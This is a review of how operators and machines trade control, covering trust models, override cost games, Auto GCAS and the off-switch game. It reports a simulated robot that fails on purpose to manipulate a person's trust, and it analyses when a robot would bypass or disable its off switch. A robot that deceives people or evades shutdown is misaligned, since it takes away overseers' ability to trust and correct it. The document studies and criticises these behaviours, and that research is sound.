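Operators often keep using a machine for some time after it starts to fail, and then keep working by hand after it has recovered. Gao and Lee adapted decision field theory to explain these delays. This psychological theory describes how a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice.

Their data came from an earlier study by See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice plant in 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began under automatic control, and participants could switch at any time. On the second and third days, either the automatic or the manual controls developed faults, which grew larger over ten trials. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise.

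In the model, the operator holds a belief about how capable the machine is, and trust moves part of the way towards that belief at each step:

trust(now) = (1 − *s*) × trust(previous) + *s* × belief(now) + random variation

Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about their own ability. The parameter *s* sets how quickly trust and self-confidence change. Gao and Lee used 0.5, which had fitted Lee and Moray's 1992 data. The operator switches to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same amount. A threshold of 0.27 fitted the data for the group that heard the informative sound.

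The table shows an invented case with these two values. The operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6, there is no random variation, and the operator's belief about the machine falls from 1 to 0.2 for three steps before recovering.

| Step | Belief about the machine | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Machine |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Machine |
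| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Machine |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Operator |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Operator |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.23 | Operator |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.31 | Machine |

At step 2, the operator trusts themselves more than the machine but leaves it in control. At step 5, they trust the machine more but are still working by hand. Comparing trust with self-confidence at either step would therefore lead to the wrong prediction.

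The operator in this example recovers trust quickly because they can see that the machine has improved. This is realistic for a radar display, which an air traffic controller can watch without acting on it. But operators can judge many machines, including a robot's navigation software, only while the machine is in control. Gao and Lee assume that in this case the operator's belief drifts slowly back towards their first impression. At the drift rate they used, the belief moves 2% of the remaining distance per step, so the operator in the table would take about 90 steps to switch back instead of three.

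Gao and Lee use this difference to explain conflicting results in earlier experiments. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after an automatic pump became more reliable, whereas operators in other studies went back to using the automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a simulation, and the earlier studies differed in other ways. Still, it suggests a practical remedy, which is to show operators what the machine would be doing while they are in control.

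The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automation, across four combinations of sound and fault order. This is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values because they fitted the same data best. The results were also very sensitive to the threshold. With no threshold, the simulated operators constantly switched back and forth, and the fit fell to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they hardly ever changed their first choice, and the fit fell to 4%. Anyone using the model for a different machine would have to estimate the threshold again.

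Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied the same problem with a real robot. Participants took it through a slalom course as fast as they could while doing other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or share the driving with it, and the researchers had programmed it to turn the wrong way at certain times. These drops in reliability changed participants' trust and how often and when they switched modes. The change in timing fits Gao and Lee's account, but doesn't by itself show that people were slow to return to autonomous driving.

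Desai and colleagues also found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a problem for any model whose main input is the machine's error rate. Two operators who see the robot make the same wrong turn may draw different conclusions if one was about to correct it and the other was busy.

### A robot that plans around intervention

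A machine can also use such a prediction to choose its next action. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that clears a table while estimating whether the person beside it will step in. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. In an earlier trial, inexperienced participants stopped the robot from taking the glass, although it was fully capable of doing so.

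The team scores points according to what happens to each object. The last row of the table, derived from these scores, gives the chance of success above which letting the robot try is the better choice.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Chance of success needed | Any | 67% | 75% |

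In the model, the person's trust determines how likely they think the robot is to succeed. They weigh this against the scores when deciding whether to intervene, with some randomness in the choice. Someone who gives the robot a 50% chance with the glass will intervene 95% of the time. At 75% they intervene half the time, and at 90% only 14%. A person with low trust may therefore let the robot take a bottle but stop it from touching the glass, so past interventions are of little use for predicting the next one without a record of what was at stake.

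To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each object. When they let the robot try, their trust rose if it succeeded and fell if it failed. When they intervened, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. As with Gao and Lee's operators, someone who takes over doesn't find out whether the machine would have succeeded.

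The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels, updates these from what happens, and chooses the sequence of actions with the best expected total score. This method, a partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan when something important is hidden. In this task, the method led the robot to take the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot that ignored changes in trust started with the glass because it was worth the most points.

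Chen and colleagues tested the two robots with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot arm. Neither robot failed during the tests. In both settings, teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points. Online, participants with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass than those with the comparison robot. With the real arm, nobody using the trust-aware robot intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass were 71% less frequent.

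This is good evidence that task order affects takeovers, but weaker evidence for the trust model. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success with the glass raised trust especially strongly among people with the comparison robot, which offset the effect of the extra interventions. The experiment also did not test a robot that always started with the easiest objects, which might have done just as well.

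A direct comparison of the models supports the same conclusion. A model with changing trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40, where higher is better), despite having more adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between users.

The same planning method can also deliberately lower trust. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose with any object. They also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person did not intervene, it dropped the bottles on purpose to make the person more likely to intervene when it reached for the glass. This strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one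 that kept trust as high as possible.

More trust is not always better, which is useful to know when designing a system that needs people to intervene at the right time. But staged failures are a risky way to prompt that intervention. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and their model does not cover what happens when someone discovers the deception. Their robot arm had few alternatives because it could not speak, but most systems can warn the operator that the next task may go wrong.

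*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) extends the approach to a robot that encounters incidents during a task. The robot updates its estimate of the person's trust based on the kind of incident, whether the person took over, and whether the robot handled the incident successfully. Models like these are difficult to compare. The review *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) found that most trust models applied to only one type of robot or interaction, and that there was no common scale for judging their accuracy.

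### Trust when the machine has more control

*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it did more of the work, which counts against predicting that they will want control back as its share grows. In the experiment, 24 people guided a robot arm in another room along a curved path while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. The system blended their input with the robot's, an arrangement called shared control. The main analysis compared rounds in which the robot's share was 20% with rounds in which it was 80%.

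Participants reported clearly more trust in the robot when it had the larger share of control. They also said the task was less demanding, although neither their tapping errors nor their pupil size confirmed this. But the robot's own input was the correct path, so the average tracking error fell from 2.16 centimetres to 0.83 when it had more control. People who tracked the path less accurately also tended to trust the robot less. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just have been more comfortable with better performance.

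The result therefore agrees with the pasteurisation experiments, in which trust followed perceived competence. It doesn't mean that giving a poor machine more control would make people trust it. The experiment also didn't measure takeovers, because participants could not change the robot's share of control during a round.

Disagreements may also damage trust more when the system has a larger share of control. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) found that conflicts with an automated system reduced people's trust more at higher levels of automation. A smooth trial like the one Pan and colleagues ran could therefore give too optimistic a picture of how people will react when a highly autonomous system starts to act against them.

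*EMMI* (2022), a paper on automated driving, cites studies in which people trusted an automated system more if they could overrule it, even when they never did. A designer who removes the override to prevent fights for control may therefore make people more reluctant to use the machine.

### The cost and chance of an override

Unlike all of these models, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes the possibility that a person tries to take over and fails. It divides a task into time steps. At each step, either the person or the machine has control, and each can act to change this or do nothing. If the machine has control and the person tries to override it, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A slow interface or an arbitration rule that favours the machine would lower *p*. If the machine offers control at the same moment, the person always gets it.

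Each combination of actions has an expected future cost. Suppose that, over the rest of the task, machine control costs 6 more than human control, perhaps because the machine drives less accurately. Trying to take over costs the person 1 in attention and effort. Offering control costs the machine 8, which could stand for the risk of a disruptive transition. The table gives costs relative to human control with no switching costs.

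| Person | Machine | Expected cost | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Does nothing | Offers control | 6 + 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Overrides | Does nothing | 1 + (1 − *p*) × 6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Overrides | Offers control | 1 + 8 | 9 | 9 |

At *p* = 0.1, the best choice is to leave the machine in control, even though the person would do better. Attempting an override loses 1 for certain and has a one-in-ten chance of saving 6, so on average it loses 0.4. At *p* = 0.5, the expected saving is 3, so the override is clearly worth trying. With these values, an override becomes worth trying once *p* exceeds 1/6.

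An operator may have little trust in a bad machine but still leave it alone because they expect an override to fail. But if the machine is about to cause a disaster, even an override with a small chance of success is worth repeating. The Lion Air pilots had good reason to keep trimming against MCAS even though each correction stopped it only temporarily.

Banik and Hovakimyan turn the table into a general rule. Let *d* be the extra cost of leaving the machine in control, *h* the cost of the person's takeover attempt and *a* the cost of the machine's offer. Their printed rule for a machine in control is:

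- leave it in control if *d* < *h*/*p*;
- override it if *h*/*p* ≤ *d* ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*);
- otherwise, make an agreed handover.

This gives the right answers for the example. At *p* = 0.1, *h*/*p* is 10, which is more than the *d* of 6, so the machine keeps control. At *p* = 0.5, the two limits are 2 and 16, and 6 lies between them, so the person should override.

But the rule does not always match the costs it is supposed to summarise. If we swap the two switching costs, so that *h* is 8 and *a* is 1, keep *p* at 0.5 and raise *d* to 12, then leaving the machine in control costs 12, an override costs 14 and an agreed handover costs 9. The handover has the lowest cost, but the rule leaves the machine in control because *d* is below the printed limit *h*/*p*, which is 16.

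The mistake comes from a missing comparison. The proof compares leaving the machine in control with an override, but not with an agreed handover. Comparing all the costs directly gives a rule with two cases:

| Chance that an override succeeds | Leave the machine in control | Override | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* at least *h*/(*h* + *a*) | *d* below *h*/*p* | *d* from *h*/*p* to *a*/(1 − *p*) | *d* above *a*/(1 − *p*) |
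| *p* below *h*/(*h* + *a*) | *d* up to *h* + *a* | Never cheapest | *d* above *h* + *a* |

The printed rule is correct in the first case. In the second, it leaves the machine in control when *d* is between *h* + *a* and *h*/*p*, although a handover would lower the cost. Some of the published results fall into the second case. In the first numerical example in *Flip-Team*, the dividing value of *p* is 0.636, and two of the three settings shown in detail, 0.4 and 0.55, are below it. A lane-keeping simulation uses 0.6, which is below the dividing value of 0.667. Banik and Hovakimyan report that their policy lowered the worst-case cost in that simulation by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. If they used the printed rule to calculate this, the best possible policy may do better. In any case, their policy did only slightly better than leaving the human in control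 throughout, which lowered the cost by 17.64%.

The meaning of *p* also changes between papers. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses the same table of costs and rule but describes *p* as the likelihood that the person will override the machine. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate it by counting how often people override a machine that has not offered control.

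The cost table applies only if *p* is the chance that an attempted override works. A person whose attempt fails has still made the effort, so the full cost *h* applies whatever the outcome, but a person who never tries incurs no such cost. If *p* = 0.1 instead meant that the person tries one time in ten and always succeeds, the expected cost in the original example would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. This is less than the 6 for leaving the machine in control, so the conclusion would be reversed. A designer who wants to use the model should measure how often attempted overrides work, for instance from a log of button presses and the resulting mode changes.

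Neither version of *p* measures trust. Banik and Hovakimyan say that trust, workload and the importance of the task influence the person's tendency to override, but that their model does not represent these factors directly. Trust would fit more naturally in the person's own estimate of *d*, because distrust raises the cost they expect under the machine's control and self-confidence lowers the cost they expect under their own. The limit *h*/*p* would then be the margin by which the person must prefer their own control before they act, like Gao and Lee's threshold. Nobody has tested this combination on real operators.

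*Principled Authority Switching* tests the model on a simulated drone that has to descend to a set altitude, with a simulated person whose *p* varies over the flight. The model's policy had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant machine control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the tracking error passed a fixed limit, did worst, at 55.3. This result is a reason for caution about switching control based on error alone, as the search robot's software does, but a test with a simulated operator can't show how a real one would respond.

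For fights over control, the most important limitation of Flip-Team is that both agents share one goal and one set of costs, so they can never disagree about whether the machine is doing badly. At the hazard sign, the operator would have put a high cost on letting the software drive away, while the software's calculation favoured returning to the planned route. The model cannot represent this difference because it has a single *d* for both. It also lets the person keep control until they agree to give it up, so the machine could not have taken the robot back.

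*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) presents an earlier version of the model in which the two agents' goals can differ in part. This covers an operator whose goals differ from the machine's, but not one who shares its goals and has information it lacks. Banik and Hovakimyan list games in which each agent has private information as future work. Until someone develops such a model, Flip-Team can help a designer decide whether an override is easy enough to use, but it cannot predict when an operator and a machine will start taking control from each other.

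## Deciding when the machine may act against the person

An operator deciding whether to take over compares the machine's likely performance with their own. A machine that can take control from a person must make a similar comparison. Its designers have to decide what to base the estimate of the person's performance on, and how low that estimate must be before the machine acts.

### Where the estimate comes from

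| Source of the estimate | What triggers a takeover | How it can misjudge the person |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A command or flight path crosses a line that the designers drew in advance | The person has a good reason to cross the line |
| Live monitoring | A measure of attention or performance falls too low | The measure misses what the person is actually doing |
| Computed trust | The person's record suggests that they will fail at this task | The record is short, or comes from a different kind of task |

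A fixed limit is the same for a test pilot and a novice. Live monitoring responds to the individual, but only through an indirect measure such as head angle.

A machine that monitors the person can take over gradually. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews cars in which the driver and the software steer together. Some of these systems adjust the software's share of control when the driver's state suggests they need help. This avoids an abrupt handover, but the driver may find it harder to tell when the software has started to overrule them.

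### A robot that computes trust in its operator

Most trust models estimate how much a person trusts a robot. In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) built one that also estimates the robot's trust in the person. They define trust as the probability that the other agent will succeed at a given task, and suggest using it to decide who should have control.

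The model has two inputs. One is a list of what each task requires, with a level from 0 to 1 for every relevant capability, such as eyesight or steering. The other is the person's record of successes and failures. For each capability, the robot stores a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* and treats every level between them as equally likely. Before any observations, *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. If a task requires level *r*, the robot's trust in the person is:

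- 1 if *r* is at or below *l*;
- (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *l*) if *r* lies between the limits;
- 0 if *r* is at or above *u*.

For a task that requires several capabilities, the robot multiplies the results. After each task it moves at most one limit per capability:

| Outcome | Where the requirement *r* lay | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Above *u* | *u* rises to *r* |
| Success | Between *l* and *u* | *l* rises to *r* |
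| Failure | Between *l* and *u* | *u* falls to *r* |
| Failure | Below *l* | *l* falls to *r* |

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to let a new operator steer through a gap that requires a steering level of 0.6. The next table shows how the robot's trust in the operator changed over three earlier tasks.

| Latest observation | *l* | *u* | Trust for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
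| Success at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Failure at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Failure at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The rule can lead to harsh conclusions quickly. If the operator succeeds once and fails once at level 0.5, both limits become 0.5. After only two tasks, the robot then has no trust in the operator for anything harder and complete trust for anything easier. A failure also counts against every capability that the task required. If a task requires 0.8 for eyesight and 0.2 for steering, a new operator who fails because they can't make out a distant sign also gets an upper limit of 0.2 for steering.

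For longer records, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues propose choosing the limits that best match the person's success rate across all tasks, which should soften these effects. In a simulation, this version's estimates became more accurate as observations accumulated, but the simulated agent's abilities never changed. Their experiment with 284 people tested only people's trust in a self-driving car, not a machine's trust in people. In that experiment, the model's average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two earlier models.

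*Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) proposes tracking the person's trust and the robot's trust together in real time, so that the robot can base its actions on both. This approach depends on what the designers count as success. If success means reaching the goal on the map, an operator who stops to read a hazard sign counts as failing.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

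Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Manufacturers disagree about whether the pilot should be able to override it.

The Airbus A320 has hard limits. While its flight computers are working normally, the pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, make the wings carry more than 2.5 times its weight, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On the Boeing 777, the pilot can override the bank limit. The control wheel pushes back when the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. This is called a soft limit.

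A hard limit lets a frightened pilot make the strongest possible input immediately without judging how much the aircraft can take. It also stops a confused pilot from undoing a correct recovery. Engineers met this problem while testing automatic ground avoidance on an experimental F-16. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* reports that pilots insisted on final authority, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. The team changed its mind after flight tests. Mark Skoog, one of the engineers, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height, and that some recoveries lost hundreds of extra feet.

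The case for soft limits is that the software's data or its designers' assumptions may be wrong. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack readings led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice during cruise, injuring more than 100 people. MCAS also acted on a false reading. Even when the data are right, staying within the limits may not be the safest choice. Airliners have to withstand one and a half times their maximum expected load, so a pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably risk bending the wings to miss it, which a hard limit would prevent.

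Hard limits therefore make most sense where the sensors are reliable and there is no time to correct a pilot's mistake. Soft limits are better where a sensor could plausibly fail or where designers cannot foresee the emergencies. But a soft limit has to give way completely when the pilot overrides it. At Nagoya, the first officer could overpower the autopilot at the elevators, but the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser against him.

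### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Pilots disliked the idea at first, but most have since accepted it.

The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness in a tight turn or losing track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warning systems produce false alarms, that pilots may misread the warnings, and that an unconscious pilot can't respond to them.

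Automation that the pilot must switch on has a similar weakness. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes a 2015 Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 people in fog at night. The crew had set up an automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. ASASI presents this as a case of distrust, but also says the crew were disoriented, so they may not have realised they needed help.

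#### The trigger and the rule against needless interventions

Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says that if a collision is imminent, the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Fighters can climb so steeply that this one manoeuvre is enough. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, says that slower aircraft need at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right.

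The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing a collision came last:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The ranking determines what the system does when its information is poor. FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a system that switches itself off when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling "up" could mean pulling into the ground. As a result, some collisions that it might have prevented will still happen. The second requirement also helps keep the system in use, because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

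The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit, to find out what pilots would regard as an interruption. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which was meant to show whether each pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues call the result a "nuisance budget", the time between when a takeover stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the strongest possible recovery would still clear the ground. A takeover has to happen within this time. Earlier projects had measured height above the ground instead of time, which works less well because a given height leaves a diving aircraft much less time than a level one.

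The recovery must also be aggressive. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalises this by requiring at least one control input to reach its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system stepped in too early. An investigator with a flight recording could use the same test to judge whether a takeover was needed.

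#### The pilot's override

Accounts differ on how much authority the pilot has over the system. Lyons and colleagues say pilots can turn it on or off during operations, and Lockheed Martin says the system has a pilot override. But EAA (2018), an association for recreational aviators, writes that the system locks the pilot's controls during a recovery.

Reports of actual recoveries suggest that the system does not lock the pilot out completely. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada in separate incidents. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 in the other, and according to the Air Force Safety Center, both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. A design that lets the pilot add to the pull-up but resists a push in the wrong direction would fit both the test team's findings and these incidents. Anyone copying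 the system should specify separately whether the pilot can disable it beforehand, cancel a recovery, and add to one.

#### Aircraft saved

Lockheed Martin says the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system and said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That total may be out of date, since it matches a company web page that describes 2019 installations as still to come.

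Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when they might have recovered by themselves. FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground in this way since the system was installed more than eight years earlier. That is strong support, although the project doesn't report flying hours or the number of aircraft with the system.

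#### What the studies of pilots found

The technology took a long time to reach ordinary squadrons. According to NASA briefing slides, it saved the experimental F-16 in 1995, 19 years before the technology entered service. The slides also list more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight by over 40 evaluation pilots. ASASI attributes the delay to distrust. This is plausible, but the early tests had also exposed technical problems, such as how to handle a pilot's input during a recovery.

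Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The main reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests and its manoeuvre, which matched what they had learned to do themselves. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as a takeover approaches, and the pilots said this helped them anticipate it.

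Test pilots see far more takeovers than other pilots do, so their views may not be typical. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) therefore interviewed operational F-16 pilots. In the first year, pilots generally received the system well and trusted it, although some factors reduced their trust. According to the National Academies, the research from 2015 to 2018 sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. The studies had no comparison group flying a version with more false alarms, so they can't establish how much of the trust came from the nuisance budget, and some may also have come from stories of colleagues whom the system had saved.

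People can also trust a system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can get, or fly more aggressively if they expect the system to save them.

Auto GCAS makes a fight for control unlikely because it acts when a conscious, well-informed pilot would want the same manoeuvre. It has one narrow job and returns control when it finishes. The search robot's software had no comparable limit. Few tasks have a boundary as clear as the ground, so most designers will need another way to decide when a machine should defer.

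### The off-switch game

Flip-Team, the switching model that gives both agents the same costs, could not represent an operator who has information the machine lacks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game of the same name that puts a value on that information.

A robot is considering an action. Its aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether the action is good for them. It has three choices:

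- act immediately, bypassing the person's off switch;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always knows which case it is, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The person's judgement is worth the difference of 4.

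Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whichever case it is. They allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is better than acting when 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, which means the person's error rate, *e*, must be below 0.4. The robot should therefore defer to someone who is wrong three times in ten, even though it expects the action to be good.

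The limit on *e* depends on how confident the robot is. With equal stakes of 10 on each side, a robot that gives the action a 90% chance of being good should defer only if *e* is below 0.1. At 99%, the limit is 0.01. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the person ever makes a mistake.

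Larger possible losses raise the limit again. If the 90% action would lose 50 when it went wrong, acting would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and deferring would be better for any *e* below about 0.36. Designers therefore need to estimate how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

#### Different kinds of human error

A single error rate does not distinguish an overcautious operator, who stops good actions, from an inattentive one, who allows bad actions. With the original numbers, a person who catches every bad action can stop up to two-thirds of the good ones before deferring becomes worse than acting. If the person allows everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting.

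If an operator distrusts the robot so much that they stop everything, waiting is worth 0. A robot that follows the game's logic would then bypass them. This could easily deepen the operator's distrust, because they would see the robot ignore its off switch. An override that the robot cannot disable prevents this, but some good actions will be lost.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. In their version people make more mistakes when little is at stake:

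probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, *U* is the action's true value to the person, and *β* measures how unreliable their choices are. With *β* at 5, the person would wrongly stop an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is:

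gain = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

*S* is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The gain increases with the robot's uncertainty and the person's responsiveness, but falls when the robot has a strong expectation about the action and the person often overrules the robot.

#### When the machine misjudges the person

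In the example with a limit of 0.4, the robot chooses according to its estimate of *e*, but the result depends on the true rate.

| True *e* | Robot's estimate | Robot's choice | Value obtained | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Waits | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Acts | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Waits | 1 | 2 |

An inaccurate estimate of the person's error rate, *e*, does no harm if it falls on the correct side of the limit. If it falls on the wrong side, the size of the loss depends on which mistake the robot makes. Ignoring a person who is right nine times in ten loses 3, while deferring to one who is right half the time loses 1. A robot that assigns equal probability to *e* being 0.1 or 0.5 should use the average, 0.3, and wait. If it assumed the worst, it would act and lose value.

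These figures support deference, but they leave out the harm from waiting. If that harm were 2, the limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. In a dive, the harm rises within seconds from almost nothing to the loss of the aircraft, so it makes sense for Auto GCAS to leave the pilot in control until the last safe moment. In a different example, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not defer to its passenger at all. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the journey more dangerous.

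#### Objections and extensions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making robots so uncertain that they always defer makes them less useful. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the model so that chance moves first and sets the action's value, describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain has less reason to allow a shutdown when facing an irrational person, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done.

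A more serious objection is that the robot's confidence may be mistaken. A robot that wrongly gives a harmful action a 99% chance of being good will calculate that it should bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer only if it is uncertain when it is wrong. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only through the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

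*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a first step in which the person sends the robot a signal about their preferences. The robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate how much they value each outcome, then acts, does nothing or defers. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If their rationality is limited, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about their preferences. The paper therefore advises against building such robots on models that produce a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. In the worked example, the robot is quite uncertain and still acts alone if it estimates *e* at 0.45.

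All these versions cover a single decision, and the 2025 paper leaves repeated interaction to later work. Repetition matters because a robot that bypasses people has fewer chances to learn how good their decisions are. Gao and Lee's operators had the same difficulty when they could not watch the automation at work. A robot that mistakenly estimates a person's error rate at 0.45 could keep acting alone indefinitely, even if the true rate were 0.1. Deferring occasionally would let it correct the estimate. Under that estimate, each deferral would reduce the expected value by only 0.5, from 2 for acting to 1.5 for waiting.

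## Finding out whether distrust is the cause

An operator may keep taking control back from a machine because they distrust it, or because the machine has the wrong goal, lacks a fact about the situation or took over at a bad moment. The operator acts in much the same way in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy. For the search robot, which researchers have studied most closely, the evidence points mainly to wrong goals. But none of those experiments varied the operators' trust, so they can't rule out distrust.

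### Four explanations for the same override

| Explanation | In the search-robot example | What should stop the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The operator expects the software to drive badly wherever it goes | Better driving, or evidence that it already drives well |
| Wrong goal | The software heads for the centre of the office while the operator wants to reach the sign | Giving the software the new goal |
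| Missing context | The software has the right goal but no record of a box that the operator is steering around | Adding the box to the map |
| Poor timing | The software has a good reason to take over but does it halfway through a turn | Waiting until the turn is complete |

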